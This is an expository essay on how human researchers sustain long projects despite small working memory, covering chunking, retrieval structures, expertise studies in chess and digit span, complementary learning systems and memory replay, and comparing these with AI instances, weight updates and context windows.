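# How human researchers sustain years of thought with a small working memory, and what AI instances lack

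## Small working memory, problems that take years

Working memory is the handful of items that a person can keep active and manipulate at one moment, such as the digits of a phone number they are about to dial or two terms of an equation they are about to combine. These items fade within seconds once attention leaves them. Long-term memory is the much larger store of what a person has learned. It keeps facts, words, skills and past events for days or decades, nearly all of them inactive at any given time.

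A mathematician may spend years on one theorem, or a biologist on one mechanism, and the finished argument can have hundreds of parts, far more than anyone can think of at once. The researcher also sleeps, teaches, goes on holiday and falls ill, then comes back to the problem. Working memory is too small and too brief to carry the work across those gaps, so something else must. The same problem arises for AI models that work on long tasks, because a model in ordinary use does not learn from its work as a person does.

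### How small it is

The classic measure is the memory span. An experimenter reads out a list at a steady pace, the listener repeats it in order, and the lists grow until the listener starts to fail. The best-known estimate from such tests, about seven items, comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), though Miller suspected it was only a coincidence that seven appeared in so many different experiments.

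Miller's more lasting contribution was to show that the limit on memory is better measured in items than in bits. An item drawn from N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, so a binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word from a list of a thousand about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, they should also be able to repeat 23 binary digits, but only two or three words. Miller reports that a researcher named Hayes tested this prediction with lists read aloud at one item a second, giving people as much time as they needed to answer. They could repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits) or about five words (50 bits). From binary digits to words, the amount of information grew more than fivefold, while the number of items fell by less than half.

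Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern in long-term memory that takes up one place in working memory. Hayes's five words contained about fifteen speech sounds, but an English speaker hears them as five chunks. Miller admitted that psychologists had no firm definition of a chunk, and this vagueness is the main reason the estimate later came down. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for a person who recognises the groups. Someone who repeats seven digits may have grouped a few of them without the experimenter's knowledge, and may also have been reciting them silently. In that case, a span of seven reflects the grouping and reciting as well as the capacity of working memory.

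In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Nelson Cowan (2010) puts the central store of working memory at three to five meaningful items in young adults. His earlier review had found an average of about four chunks. He separated pure capacity estimates from compound ones, in which nobody can tell how many separate chunks the person is holding. The figure of four also had some support from theory. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the modeller Stephen Grossberg had already predicted that a span of seven would shrink to about four without help from learned patterns.

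The number of items a person appears to hold in working memory can depend on whether they are able to rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises work by Chen and Cowan, who gave people lists of single words and lists of word pairs they had learned thoroughly beforehand. Participants had to keep saying something irrelevant aloud, a technique called articulatory suppression, which prevented silent rehearsal. They recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list and whether a chunk was one word or two. In an earlier study, Chen and Cowan let people rehearse and scored the order of recall strictly. Four learned pairs were then about as hard as eight single words, which suggests a limit of eight words, presumably because rehearsal takes time.

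Even the lower figure varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, between four and five for colours, and only one or two for shaded cubes. Psychologists also disagree about what the limit applies to. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on a randomly chosen word from a list they had just seen. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. He infers that people retain the words but lose the bindings, which are temporary links such as the one between a word and its position. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found a limit on the words too. It appeared in the experiment that drew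 its words from a small pool and often repeated them, so that people had to know whether a word belonged to the current list at all. Either account has much the same practical result for someone in the middle of a long argument, who can keep only a few things in their right relation to one another at once.

Without rehearsal, the store also loses its contents after about 15 to 20 seconds, a figure that *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* traces to experiments by Brown and by Peterson and Peterson. Rehearsal can extend this indefinitely, but people stop rehearsing when they fall asleep.

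Theories differ on how working memory relates to long-term memory. Alan Baddeley attributes the limits to several specialised stores, including one for sounds and one for images. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a different idea, common to many current models, that working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory. Cowan's version, as *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* explains it, adds a narrow focus of attention that takes in a small amount of the active material and can move from moment to moment. If that is right, the figure of three to five chunks limits how much a person can attend to at once, but not how much relevant knowledge they can draw on. An expert and a beginner could have equally small working memories and still differ enormously in how much knowledge each item brings to mind.

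### What has to survive until morning

Suppose a mathematician wants to show that the areas under a sequence of curves, drawn between 0 and 1, approach the area under their limit curve. By six in the evening she has proved this for any stretch that stays clear of zero. Near zero the curves have spikes that grow taller and narrower. She tried the standard tool, the dominated convergence theorem, which needs a single curve of finite area lying above all the others, but any curve high enough to clear the spikes turned out to have infinite area. She needs another way to show that the area inside the spikes shrinks to zero, and she goes home planning to start tomorrow by estimating their height times their width.

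To go on in the morning, and not begin again, she needs:

- Her results. The areas converge away from zero. She also has to know how far to trust this, since an argument she checked twice and one she sketched on the back of an envelope call for different treatment.
- The open questions. Does the area inside the spikes shrink to zero, and are the spikes the only obstacle?
- The current plan, which is to estimate height times width, starting with the simplest family of curves.
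- The failed attempts, with the reasons they failed. If she forgets the attempt, she will probably reach for the same theorem again, because it is the obvious one to try. If she remembers only that it "didn't work", she may make the opposite mistake. Should she later find that the spikes are lower than she thought, a curve of finite area might fit above them after all, and only someone who remembers the reason for the failure will see that the theorem is available again.
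- The judgement that she never wrote down. She has a feeling that the spikes are harmless, because in the few cases she worked out they narrowed faster than they rose. She trusts one of her lemmas less than the others. She has a rough sense of how many days the height-times-width idea deserves before she drops it.

None of this can stay in working memory. Each item has to enter long-term memory, where consolidation (the process by which a new memory becomes stable and part of existing knowledge) takes time, or be written down or told to a colleague. The last item on the list, a mild distrust of the lemma, is the hardest to store. The mathematician can easily write the lemma in a notebook, but it is less clear what she would write to preserve the distrust, which she may not notice until she has to decide whether to build on the lemma.

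An episode is one continuous stretch of work on a problem, and the restart overhead is the time it takes at the start of an episode to recover where the work stood. For an AI model, the overhead can also be an amount of text. A researcher who spends the first half hour of a four-hour episode finding her place uses an eighth of the episode on the restart. Over three years of daily work, she does this several hundred times. If she also forgets why earlier attempts failed, she loses more time, because she spends some of the rest of the episode repeating them.

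### AI instances, weights and context windows

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A weight update is any change to those numbers, and it normally happens only during training, not while people use the model. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An AI instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A thousand instances can run at once on identical weights, each with different text in its context.

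Customers often cannot change a model's weights. OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning (further training on material the customer chooses) as unsupported. A laboratory could still train a later model on the record of an instance's work, but the instance that did the work would not have learned from it in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the data on which the model was trained. The comparison is natural, but the window is far larger than human working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page from late 2026, lists windows of one million tokens for all four of its latest models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). OpenAI gives 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 1.05 million for its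 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* documentation gives a maximum input of 1,048,576 tokens for that older model. For the newer Gemini 4 Neon, NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google's model card for a limit of one million tokens, input and output together. A million tokens is thus the usual size among these developers, though perhaps not for long. In December 2026 a company called Subquadratic released Savant, a model for what Dotson (2026) describes as ultra-long context in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

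Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens correspond to about 60 to 80 English words. The ratio differs somewhat between models, but a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words, compared with the five words Hayes's listeners could remember.

A context window holds more than a hundred thousand times as many tokens as working memory holds chunks, but that ratio overstates the difference, because a token is often less than a word, while a chunk can be a whole theorem to someone who knows it well. Still, no mathematician can recite the ten pages she wrote yesterday, and an instance with those pages in its window can usually copy them out. The text also does not fade after twenty seconds. Anthropic says that earlier turns of a conversation stay in the window in full as it fills, though accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. A context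 window therefore resembles a desk covered in working papers at least as much as human working memory. Instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own output all take up space in the window.

So capacity alone cannot explain why people can stay with a problem for years, or what an AI instance would need to do the same. The instance has far more exact text within reach than a person does. The more important difference is in what remains after a day's work. By evening the mathematician's long-term memory has changed, partly in ways she could not describe, and she still has those changes when she resumes work the next day. A new instance starts in the morning with the same weights as the instance that stopped the night before, plus whatever text someone has put in its window. That text can easily include the results, the open questions, the plan and a list of failures with their reasons.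 But a feeling that the spikes are harmless carries over only if the previous instance put it into words.

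## Chunks and retrieval structures: how expertise extends working memory

For the mathematician with the spikes, the dominated convergence theorem takes up one place in working memory, and thinking of it brings back its conditions, its proof and several cases where it fails. A first-year student would have to keep those pieces in mind separately and would soon run out of room. To study how people gain this advantage, psychologists have mainly used chess positions and lists of digits, because they can count exactly how much of these an expert remembers.

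### Real and random chess positions

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. As Gobet (2000) recounts in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, de Groot was surprised that the stronger players found better moves without searching deeper or considering more possibilities than the weaker ones. He suspected that the stronger players saw more in the position to begin with, so he showed players a board for two to fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. The masters did this far better than the weaker players.

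William Chase and Herbert Simon took this further in 1973 by showing chess positions for five seconds to a beginner, a strong amateur and a master (described in Delaney, 2018, *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise Research*). When the positions made sense as chess, the master remembered much more than the other two. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives the usual result for such positions as nearly the whole board for masters and three or four pieces for novices. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did about equally badly. A master with a better general memory would have remembered more of the random boards too. Later experiments found a small advantage for masters on random boards, but Gobet puts their score after a brief look at only 5.5 pieces out of 25.

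Chase and Simon concluded that a master has learned a huge number of chunks, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Estimates run up to 100,000. On seeing a board, the master recognises a handful of these patterns, keeps a label for each in working memory, and later uses the labels to fetch the patterns from long-term memory. Each pattern also brings plausible moves and plans to mind, which would explain why de Groot's masters found better moves without searching further.

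This theory didn't explain why the master often recalled more than working memory should hold, even when Chase and Simon counted patterns instead of pieces. Neil Charness then gave players a different task between seeing the board and recalling it, and they forgot very little. If the labels had been in working memory, the second task should have pushed them out. The position must have reached long-term memory within seconds, and psychologists at the time thought long-term storage was much too slow and unreliable for that.

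### From seven digits to eighty

Chase and Anders Ericsson found out how such fast storage could work by training an undergraduate with an average memory. Their papers call him SF, and Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* identifies him as Steve Faloon. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that they read him random digits at one per second. If he repeated a list correctly, the next was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. Over those 250-plus hours, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80.

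For the first four days SF mostly repeated the digits to himself. He reached eight or nine digits and told the experimenters he could not improve. On the fifth day he jumped past ten. He was a serious long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as race times. He heard 3492 as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added years (1943 was "near the end of World War II") and ages, for groups that could not be times. He coded 896 as a very old man of 89.6, because 8:96 is not a possible time. After a hundred sessions he could code 95% of what he heard, about two-thirds of it as running times.

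Two experiments tested whether the coding was responsible. Chase and Ericsson first gave SF lists from which they had removed every running time and easy pattern, and his span fell by about 20%. He kept it from falling further by improvising, such as by turning 564 into 6:04 and remembering that he had converted it. They then gave him lists made entirely of running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5. After three months of training he could still repeat only about six consonants, so practice had not enlarged his working memory in general.

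One of SF's lists from day 39 illustrates the scheme. He had just reached a new record of 22 digits: 4131778406034948709462. He split them into six groups. The last column of the table applies rules he invented about a month later.

| Digits | What SF made of them on day 39 | Under his later rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4131 | a mile in 4:13.1 | the same |
| 7784 | no code, "just remembered" | two people aged 77 and 84 |
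| 0603 | a mile in 6:03 | the same |
| 494 | no code | a person aged 49.4 |
| 870 | no code | a person aged 87.0 |
| 9462 | two miles in 9:46.2 | the same |

Coding reduces 22 items to six, but this alone could not have taken SF to 80. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, point out that someone with a span of seven who packs four digits into each item should get stuck at 28 digits. Another of their subjects coded digits as dates and times of day, so that 9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m., but she formed her groups as they occurred to her and tried to hold them all in working memory. She stalled at about 18 digits, or four groups, and gave up after a hundred hours.

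Unlike her, SF had what Chase and Ericsson called a retrieval structure, a learned set of cues that lets a person store items in long-term memory and fetch them quickly. The best-known example is the ancient method of loci. Someone memorises the rooms of a building, imagines one item in each room, and recalls the list by mentally walking through the building. Instead of rooms, SF used positions in a grouping that he chose before he heard the first digit. On day 39 he used three groups of four digits, then two groups of three, then a last group that he kept repeating to himself. When he recalled the list, the cue "the first group of four" was enough to bring back the 4:13.1 mile.

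SF could keep only three or four groups in order. Each time he went beyond that, his progress stalled until he added another level, first putting groups inside larger groups and eventually putting those inside clusters. If nothing in the structure has more than four parts, one level holds up to 4 digits, two levels hold 16 and three hold 64, and SF still never has to deal with more than four things at once.

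Several observations support this account. Chase and Ericsson read SF a group of digits from a list he had just heard and asked him for the group before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds if both belonged to the same larger group and about 10 seconds if they did not. When they stopped him halfway through a list, he was aware only of the last few seconds: up to three new digits, the previous group, and whatever that group had reminded him of. When he recited the alphabet for twenty seconds after a list, he forgot little more than the final group. By the end of his training, he could recall over 90% of the digits from a whole session.

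His coding scheme and retrieval structure were essentially complete after a hundred hours, but his span kept growing. Chase and Ericsson attributed the later gains to speed, since he found each code faster, though they admitted they had less evidence for this.

Other people have developed digit spans like SF's. A second runner, DD, learned his system and reached 68 digits in 286 sessions. Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) report in *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV* that DD could recall 104 after about 865 sessions. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits, though some of their lists were presented more slowly. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues report in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that even Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising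 67,890 decimals of pi, has a normal digit span.

### Long-term working memory

SF only had to store digits and repeat them, but a chess player or a scientist also has to think with what they have stored. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the account to cover this kind of thinking in their theory of long-term working memory. They proposed that experts learn to store intermediate results in long-term memory and keep only a few cues in working memory, which let them retrieve the results almost at once. Some of these cues belong to a retrieval structure, and others come from associations between the new material and what the expert already knows. Delaney explains that the skill includes judging which results will be needed later, because an expert has to store them in a form that suits their later use.

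In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson apply the idea to reading, which they treat as an expert skill, and one that most adults have. Someone in the middle of a chapter cannot keep the previous page in working memory, but still understands who "she" is and why she has left the house. On this theory, the reader builds a structure for the text in long-term memory, and each new sentence supplies cues for retrieving the relevant part.

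Interruptions can test whether readers store a text in long-term memory as they read. A demanding task fills working memory, so a reader should be able to resume from the next sentence only if the earlier text is already in long-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch claimed that an interruption cannot disrupt what the reader has already stored this way. Foroughi and colleagues challenged this in 2015 and 2016, when they found that longer and more demanding interruptions reduced comprehension, at least in people with low working memory capacity. Delaney notes a similar pattern in chess, where most interruptions do no harm but long, demanding ones have small but reliable effects. He thinks the theory still holds in a weaker form, because psychologists were originally surprised by how much people retained.

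Expertise reduces the burden on working memory, but the size of working memory still matters. Ericsson and Kintsch had also suggested that people with a large working memory read better merely because they have had more practice at reading. That now looks doubtful, because tests of working memory that involve little reading predict comprehension too. Kellogg's *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production* reports a comparable result for writing. When 80 college students wrote about baseball, their knowledge of the game and their general verbal ability independently affected how well they wrote.

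### Gobet's objection and the theory of templates

Gobet accepts that experts can store new material quickly, but argues that Ericsson and Kintsch used "retrieval structure" for very different structures. SF's grouping scheme took months to build, was ready before each list began, and worked for any digits. A reader builds a structure for a text in seconds, can use it only for that text, and finds it harder to use as the text goes on. Ericsson and Kintsch also counted a reader's general knowledge of the subject as a source of retrieval structures. Evidence that SF had the first kind is little help in judging whether a physicist or a doctor has anything like it.

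The debate centred on chess. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that masters use a mental board with 64 labelled squares. If so, a master with enough time should be able to store a random position, just as SF stored random digits. In experiments by Pertti Saariluoma, skilled players heard positions read out at one piece every two seconds. They recalled between 80 and 90% of a game position, but only about 60% of a random one. In another experiment, Saariluoma dictated sequences of moves and asked where the pieces had ended up. Masters got more than 90% right when the moves were legal, even if he had picked them at random, but only about 20% when the sequence could include illegal moves. If they were using a mental board with 64 labelled squares, they should have been able to follow illegal moves as easily as legal ones.

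In *Long-Term Working Memory*, Gobet (2000) also turned the theory into a computer program with a mental board, and varied the chance that the program would succeed in storing a piece there. When storage always succeeded, the program recalled every position perfectly, including random ones. It matched the human scores on random boards only when he set the chance at 40% or lower, which suggests that a mental board contributes much less than Ericsson and Kintsch thought. The results also depended heavily on the settings. On random boards, scores covered about half the possible range, even when he left out settings of zero. The original theory was stated in words and specified none of these numbers, so it was hard to test.

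Gobet and Simon's alternative, template theory, starts from Chase and Simon's chunks. A pattern that a player meets very often grows into a template, which has a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces and slots for the parts that vary. In one type of position, for instance, a key square may hold a knight, a bishop or nothing. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but a player can fill a slot in a fraction of a second. A template helps only if something on the board calls it to mind, which rarely happens in a random position. The theory also fits the finding that players who see several boards in quick succession begin to struggle at four or five. One master practised this for 150 sessions with a special mnemonic and levelled off at about eight boards.

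Ericsson and Kintsch replied in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures* (2000), and Gobet summarizes their main points in his response, *Retrieval structures and schemata* (2000). They said that they had never meant to cover every kind of expert memory, and had left out studies of it unless superior memory defined the expertise. They also said that they had meant to describe different kinds of association within one memory, not two independent mechanisms. Gobet welcomed both points as clarifications, though he thought readers could hardly have guessed the first from the original paper. Ericsson and Kintsch also argued that template theory explains how players remember a position, while their own theory explains how players choose a move. Gobet replied that he had also used templates to model the search for a move.

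Ericsson and Kintsch also disagreed with Gobet about how closely memory and skill are related. Ericsson and a colleague had taught a woman with no chess experience to memorise positions. After 50 hours she was good at it, but what she had learned didn't help her play. Ericsson and Kintsch took such results as a reason to doubt that superior memory explains superior play. Gobet answered that she had learned only a small part of what experts know, and that experts also learn which moves go with which patterns.

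Gobet has the stronger argument about chess. People seem to have a general-purpose scheme like SF's only if they deliberately built it to remember things, and few researchers have done that. Researchers are more like the chess master, who remembers material well when it resembles something familiar. The dispute matters less for the broader question, because both sides agree that experts can store new material in long-term memory within seconds by attaching it to what they already know. Delaney suggests that psychologists may need both theories, or a new one that replaces them.

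### How expert knowledge changes over the years

Experts also come to organise what they know differently. This takes years, unlike the sudden change of view that can make a single problem solvable.

In a classic 1981 study, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser had novices and experts sort physics problems into groups. Novices sorted them by visible features, such as a pulley, while experts sorted them by the physics needed to solve them. An expert might group a block sliding down a smooth ramp with a weight bouncing on a spring, because both problems can be solved using conservation of energy. A novice who groups the first with ramp problems and the second with spring problems has no reason to think of one while working on the other.

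Memory experiments in other fields gave similar results. Chase and Ericsson describe a study by Ben Shneiderman, who showed people a short computer program and asked them to write it down from memory. People with more experience recalled many more lines perfectly, but experience made almost no difference when he scrambled the lines. The most experienced recalled about 18 lines of the real program and 6 of the scrambled one. When experienced programmers made mistakes, they renamed a variable consistently throughout or swapped lines whose order did not affect the result. They had evidently remembered what the program did and worked out the lines from that. Architects recall building plans room by room. People who know baseball well remember sequences of play better, presumably because they relate each event to the aim of scoring runs.

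Better organisation does not always lead to better recall. In several studies of medicine, people at an intermediate level remembered more about a patient's case than experts did. Gobet lists several possible reasons: experts may reach a diagnosis sooner and spend less time on the details, they may be used to having the notes at hand, or they may concentrate on a more abstract summary of the case. The finding is hard to interpret because the experts were also nearly always older, and memory declines with age. It does at least show that the number of details someone can repeat is a poor measure of how well they understand a case.

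Expert knowledge can also hinder thinking. Delaney cites work by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, who found that the patterns chess masters first recognised in a position could constrain their later thinking.

### From chess and digits to research

These findings explain much of how a researcher can work on a problem far too large for working memory. Years in the field have given the mathematician chunks as big as whole theorems, so three or four of them can cover most of an argument. She can store a new lemma quickly because it resembles others she knows. After working on something else, she can recall it by thinking of the part of the proof where it belongs. She can now follow some arguments that were too long for her five years ago, although her working memory has not grown.

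Chunks and retrieval structures explain much less about discovery than about recall. In a digit-recall test, the experimenter already knows the correct answer, and a chess master works with patterns that have come up in thousands of earlier games. A researcher at the edge of a field may face something closer to a random board, where familiar patterns do not apply and the expert's advantage shrinks. Someone has to find the new pattern first, and a recall test cannot show how they do it. Remembering a problem well is also different from knowing what to do with it, as shown by the woman who learned to memorise chess positions but not to play.

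The experiments also cover short periods. After four months of practice, SF could still recognise many of the digits he had heard earlier in the same week, which is impressive for meaningless material. But even at the end of a single session, when he could recall nearly every group, he generally could not recall their order. He had used the same positions for one list after another, so remembering one group no longer helped him remember the groups next to it. Losing the order would be serious for the mathematician, since a proof consists largely of the order in which its steps depend on one another.

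## Two learning systems: how new experience becomes lasting knowledge

The digits SF memorised never became part of his wider knowledge. A researcher needs memories that last for years and connect with the rest of what she knows. The strongest evidence that forming such memories takes a separate process, called consolidation, comes from people who have lost the ability to consolidate new memories.

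### What H.M. lost and what he kept

In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., by removing large parts of the hippocampus and the tissue around it on both sides of his brain. The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe. He could still keep a few digits in mind for as long as he rehearsed them, so his working memory had survived. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly describe his intellect as intact and his older memories as apparently spared. But he had profound amnesia for events after the operation (anterograde) and for the weeks and months just before it (retrograde).

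H.M. could still learn some things. Over several days he got better at tracing a figure that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember having practised. Other patients with similar damage have learned to read mirror-reversed print. After studying items built by hidden rules, they can also judge as well as anyone whether a new item follows those rules. But they do very badly at learning arbitrary pairs of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and new facts. Even severe amnesics can gradually learn a fact with enough repetition, but they can often use it only in the setting where they learned it.

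Retrograde amnesia offers further evidence. It is worst for the period just before the damage and milder for earlier periods, though in some severe cases it reaches back 15 years or more. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance when tested, while rats that lost it later did much better. The memory must have changed in the meantime, because waiting would not have helped if the brain had made two copies at the start and the one in the hippocampus had simply faded faster. McClelland and colleagues propose that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had gradually taken over the memory.

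This raises the question of why the neocortex doesn't store the memory straight away. Their answer came from artificial neural networks.

### Why one fast learner fails

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. In training, a program shows the network an example, compares its output with the correct answer, and adjusts every weight by the rule

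w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights and L for the error on the current example. The gradient, ∇L, measures how fast L rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it reduces the error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The rule uses only the current example, and nothing in it protects what the network already gets right.

A tiny network is trained to output 1 if a bird can fly and 0 if it cannot. It has one input for "bird" and one for "penguin", and it adds up the weights of whichever inputs are on. It has already learned about robins, so the bird weight is 1 and the penguin weight is 0. A penguin turns on both inputs, so the output is 1 when it should be 0. If L is half the squared error, the gradient for each active weight equals the error, 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1. The output for penguins improves from 1 to 0.8, but the output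 for robins also drops, from 1 to 0.9.

The table compares training on penguins alone with training that follows each penguin with nine robins.

| Training | Times the network has seen a penguin | Output for penguin (should be 0) | Output for robin (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penguins alone | 14 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Mixed with robins | 14 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Mixed with robins | 30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

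A bird weight of 1 and a penguin weight of −1 would get both birds right. Training on penguins alone never reaches these weights, because the error disappears once they are at 0.5 and −0.5. By then, the network's output for robins is halfway between yes and no. In mixed training, the robin examples keep raising the bird weight, so the penguin weight has to fall further to correct the output for penguins. The output for robins never falls below 0.87. Mixed training takes longer, since the network has to see the penguin about twice as often, along with 270 robins.

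Researchers use the term "interleaved training" for mixing old and new examples, and "catastrophic interference" for the loss of old knowledge when a network trains only on new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this loss in 1989 with a standard memory experiment. People learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners. Learning the second list weakens their memory of the first, but they can still recall more than half of it. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

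McClelland and colleagues used a larger network, designed by David Rumelhart, that had learned facts about eight plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and does not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it began to treat all the animals, and to some extent even the plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier facts, the network learned more slowly but with very little interference. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes the same problem in a speech-recognition network, which would overwrite other words if it were trained on one new word by itself. People can learn at least some aspects of a new word quickly, so they presumably do not rely on such a network alone.

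A network with separate weights for each item would avoid interference, but it couldn't apply what it learned about one item to similar ones, which is the main benefit of sharing weights. Rumelhart's network started with random weights, and early in training its internal code for an oak was closer to its code for a canary than to its code for a pine. After many passes through the facts, it had separated plants from animals, and later birds from fish and trees from flowers, without being given these categories. When McClelland and colleagues then taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old facts, it also gave the right answers about what sparrows can do, because sparrows, robins and canaries had similar codes and so used many of the same weights.

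*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives two reasons to learn slowly besides avoiding interference. First, a single experience is only one sample of the world, and learning in small steps averages over many samples. Second, the best value for each weight depends on all the others, so early in training the error is only a weak and noisy guide to what to change.

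### A fast store that trains a slow one

An animal sometimes has to learn quickly. In Kumaran and colleagues' example, someone who meets a lion at a watering hole should not need several more meetings before avoiding the place. Complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995, holds that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, and the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common.

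The hippocampus can learn quickly because it gives similar experiences very different codes, a process called pattern separation. Suppose there are five input units, and two experiences each turn on three of them, with two in common. Their inputs overlap by two-thirds. Now add ten units, one for each pair of inputs, that respond only when both inputs in their pair are on. Each experience turns on three of these units, but the two experiences share only one, so the overlap falls to a third. The dentate gyrus, an area at the entrance to the hippocampus, probably uses larger combinations and separates experiences even more. Researchers believe only about 0.5 to 1% of its cells are active at once. With so little overlap, the hippocampus can make large changes for one memory without damaging many others.

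The hippocampus can also restore a whole memory from part of it, which is called pattern completion. During the experience, the connections between active cells grow stronger, so if the watering hole later reactivates some of those cells, they reactivate the rest, including the ones for the lion. But codes that keep similar experiences apart also hide what those experiences have in common. The hippocampus also has limited room, so on its own it would be a poor place to build up knowledge of a field.

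In this theory, replay links the two systems by reactivating patterns of brain activity from earlier experience. Each time the hippocampus replays an event, the neocortex adjusts its connections a little. Other memories are replayed in between, so the neocortex gets interleaved training even though the event happened only once. After enough replay, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as the teacher of the neocortex.

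Most of the evidence for replay comes from rodents. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place, so the cells fire in a recognisable sequence as the rat runs through a maze. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells repeat the sequence about 20 times faster, during short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. At that speed, the brain can replay one event many times in a single period of sleep. Replay also appears to help memory. Researchers have impaired consolidation in rats by disrupting ripples, and *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reports that making ripples longer improves memory.

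The evidence in people is less direct. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 25 people as they learned a sequence of movements with short rests. People with more replay during the rests also improved more over those rests early in learning. This is a correlation, and it concerns a motor skill rather than knowledge of facts.

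Exactly how the brain mixes old and new memories is still uncertain. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) reports that during non-REM sleep, mice mostly replayed recent experiences while their pupils were small and older ones while their pupils were large. This pattern is more orderly than the random replay that a simple version of the theory would suggest. Disrupting ripples in the small-pupil periods impaired recall of recent memories, but disrupting them in the large-pupil periods had no effect on behaviour. The brain may therefore prevent interference partly by replaying old and new memories at different times. Not all of this happens during sleep. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that the joint reactivation that links memories from different days occurred mostly while the animals were awake.

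In 2016, Kumaran and colleagues also gave replay a larger role. Animals replay some events more often than others, and they seem to favor rewarding ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus gives extra weight to experiences that are surprising, rewarding or informative, so that the neocortex does not learn only what is most common. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one should remember the vicious dog and revise what she believes about dogs. If her neocortex counted every meeting equally, the vicious dog would have little effect on that belief. The same mechanism could do harm, and they mention post-traumatic stress disorder as a possible case, in which one terrible event replays until it dominates. If they are right, a researcher's strange result might influence her later thinking more than a hundred ordinary ones, though nobody has tested this on researchers.

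### New knowledge that fits

The most serious challenge to the original theory came from experiments on rats by Dorothy Tse and colleagues, published in 2007 and 2011. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes them. Over several weeks, rats learned where to dig for food in an arena. Before setting out, they tasted one of six flavours, each of which indicated a different place. Tse and colleagues then replaced two of the flavours with new ones and put the food for these in new places close to the old ones. The rats learned the new places in a single session. Two days later, the experimenters removed the hippocampus in some of the rats, and these rats still remembered both the old places and the new.

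Under the theory, a memory could take years to become independent of the hippocampus, but in the rats it took at most 48 hours. This happened only because they already knew the arena. Psychologists call such organised knowledge a schema. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned as slowly as they had the first time. The rats also needed the hippocampus for the initial learning, because those that had lost it could not learn any more new pairs.

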